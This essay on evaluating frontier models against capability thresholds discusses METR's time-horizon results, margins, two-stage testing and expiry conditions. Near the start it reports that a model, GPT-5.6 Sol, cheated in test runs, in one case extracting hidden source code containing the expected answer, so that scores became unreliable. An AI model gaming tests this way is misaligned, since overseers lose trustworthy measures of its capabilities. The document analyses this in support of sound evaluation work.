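By June 2026, METR's method no longer worked for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

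| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2.7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | Not given | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | About 3.8 hours | Over 270 hours |

When a model cheats to get the answer in a test run, the tester can't tell whether it could have done the work without cheating. Such runs were rare enough in 2025 to change the result by about an hour, but in 2026 they changed it by a factor of more than 20, and METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

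METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is weaker support than a test with a clear upper limit, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend based on earlier models is least useful when a new model departs from it. METR's short report also gives no numerical margin and no deadline for rechecking the conclusion.

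METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that month. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit but did not find one. It needed more hard tasks, and it also relied partly on the trend and on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR ran only a few tests itself and mainly used material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

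The September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was even narrower. METR had access for 10 business days, used five tasks and said it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

One response is to examine the company as well as the model. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to a large amount of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

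Such access can reveal things a benchmark cannot, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR found open to several interpretations.

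### Too little testing or too wide a margin

A very wide margin makes it less likely that a dangerous model goes without safeguards, but it may put every new model above the threshold, including harmless ones. The result then doesn't help the developer decide which models need stronger safeguards.

A cautious margin can quickly become too wide. In its 2024 protocol, METR suggested, as a very conservative limit, that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The protocol calculates horizons differently from METR's later reports, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would almost certainly have exceeded that limit, yet METR judged its risk to be low.

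Developers may also stop taking such thresholds seriously. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the result. He would prefer developers to honour the threshold anyway.

The right margin depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million, and leaving them off a model that needs them would cause $1 billion of harm on average. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1%. In the invented example, with its uncertain allowances, a measured score of 21% or less would justify leaving them off. If the expected harm were $50 million, the cut-off would be a 20% chance, and a score of 28% would be low enough. Nobody can estimate these costs precisely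 for a catastrophe, but a single margin for all dangers would be hard to defend.

Testing in two stages can avoid some of the conflict. The first test takes little effort and has a wide margin, and a model that doesn't score clearly below the threshold goes on to a more thorough test. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easy tests and weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation properly by the time a model reaches a dangerous level. The first test could consist of the easier parts of an attack, because a model that can't do those is unlikely to manage the whole attack.

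METR intended its 2024 protocol as a first stage of this kind. If a model failed, the next step would often be to pause and develop better tests before adopting expensive safeguards. But METR also recognized that a developer under pressure could design the second test to get the result it wanted. A second stage also requires harder tasks, and METR had no such set ready for Mythos 5.

I think the developer should therefore publish the second test's tasks and pass mark, or give them to an outside reviewer, before running the first test. If no adequate second test is available, the fair conclusion is that nobody knows whether the model is below the threshold.

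### What testers have to state

A judgment that a model is below a threshold holds only under certain conditions, so testers have to state them. The table continues the invented example, in which the model scored 40% with the better scaffold and larger budget.

| | What the testers state | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | The four they tried, with version numbers | A new scaffold that does clearly better on similar tasks |
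| Tools | A command line and a web browser | Access to specialised hacking software |
| Tuning | Training to follow instructions and not refuse, but none on hacking | A service that lets customers fine-tune the model |
| Budget | $1,000 of computing per task, with the number of tokens it bought | A large fall in prices |
| Actor | A gang with a few skilled programmers and $1,000 per target | Signs that a richer group wants to use the model |
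| Margin | 4 points between the high end of 46% and the threshold | Evidence that the error was larger than estimated |
| Expiry | Four months | Release or theft of the weights |

The testing budget has to match what the actor could spend. At $10 a run, the gang's $1,000 would pay for about 100 attempts on each target. Allowing only one attempt would test what a gang with $10 per target could do.

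The expiry date depends on the margin. If better scaffolds and methods have been adding about 1 point a month on similar tasks, a 4-point margin lasts about four months. Progress may come in jumps, so the testers also need to watch for the events in the last column and retest early if one occurs.

Stating the conditions under which a judgment holds lets others find the weak point in the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A reviewer can reach that conclusion without proving that the model is dangerous, because the developer is claiming safety and has to support that claim.

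No date in the last row would be right for weights that anyone can download, because a 4-point margin is far too small to cover every later improvement.
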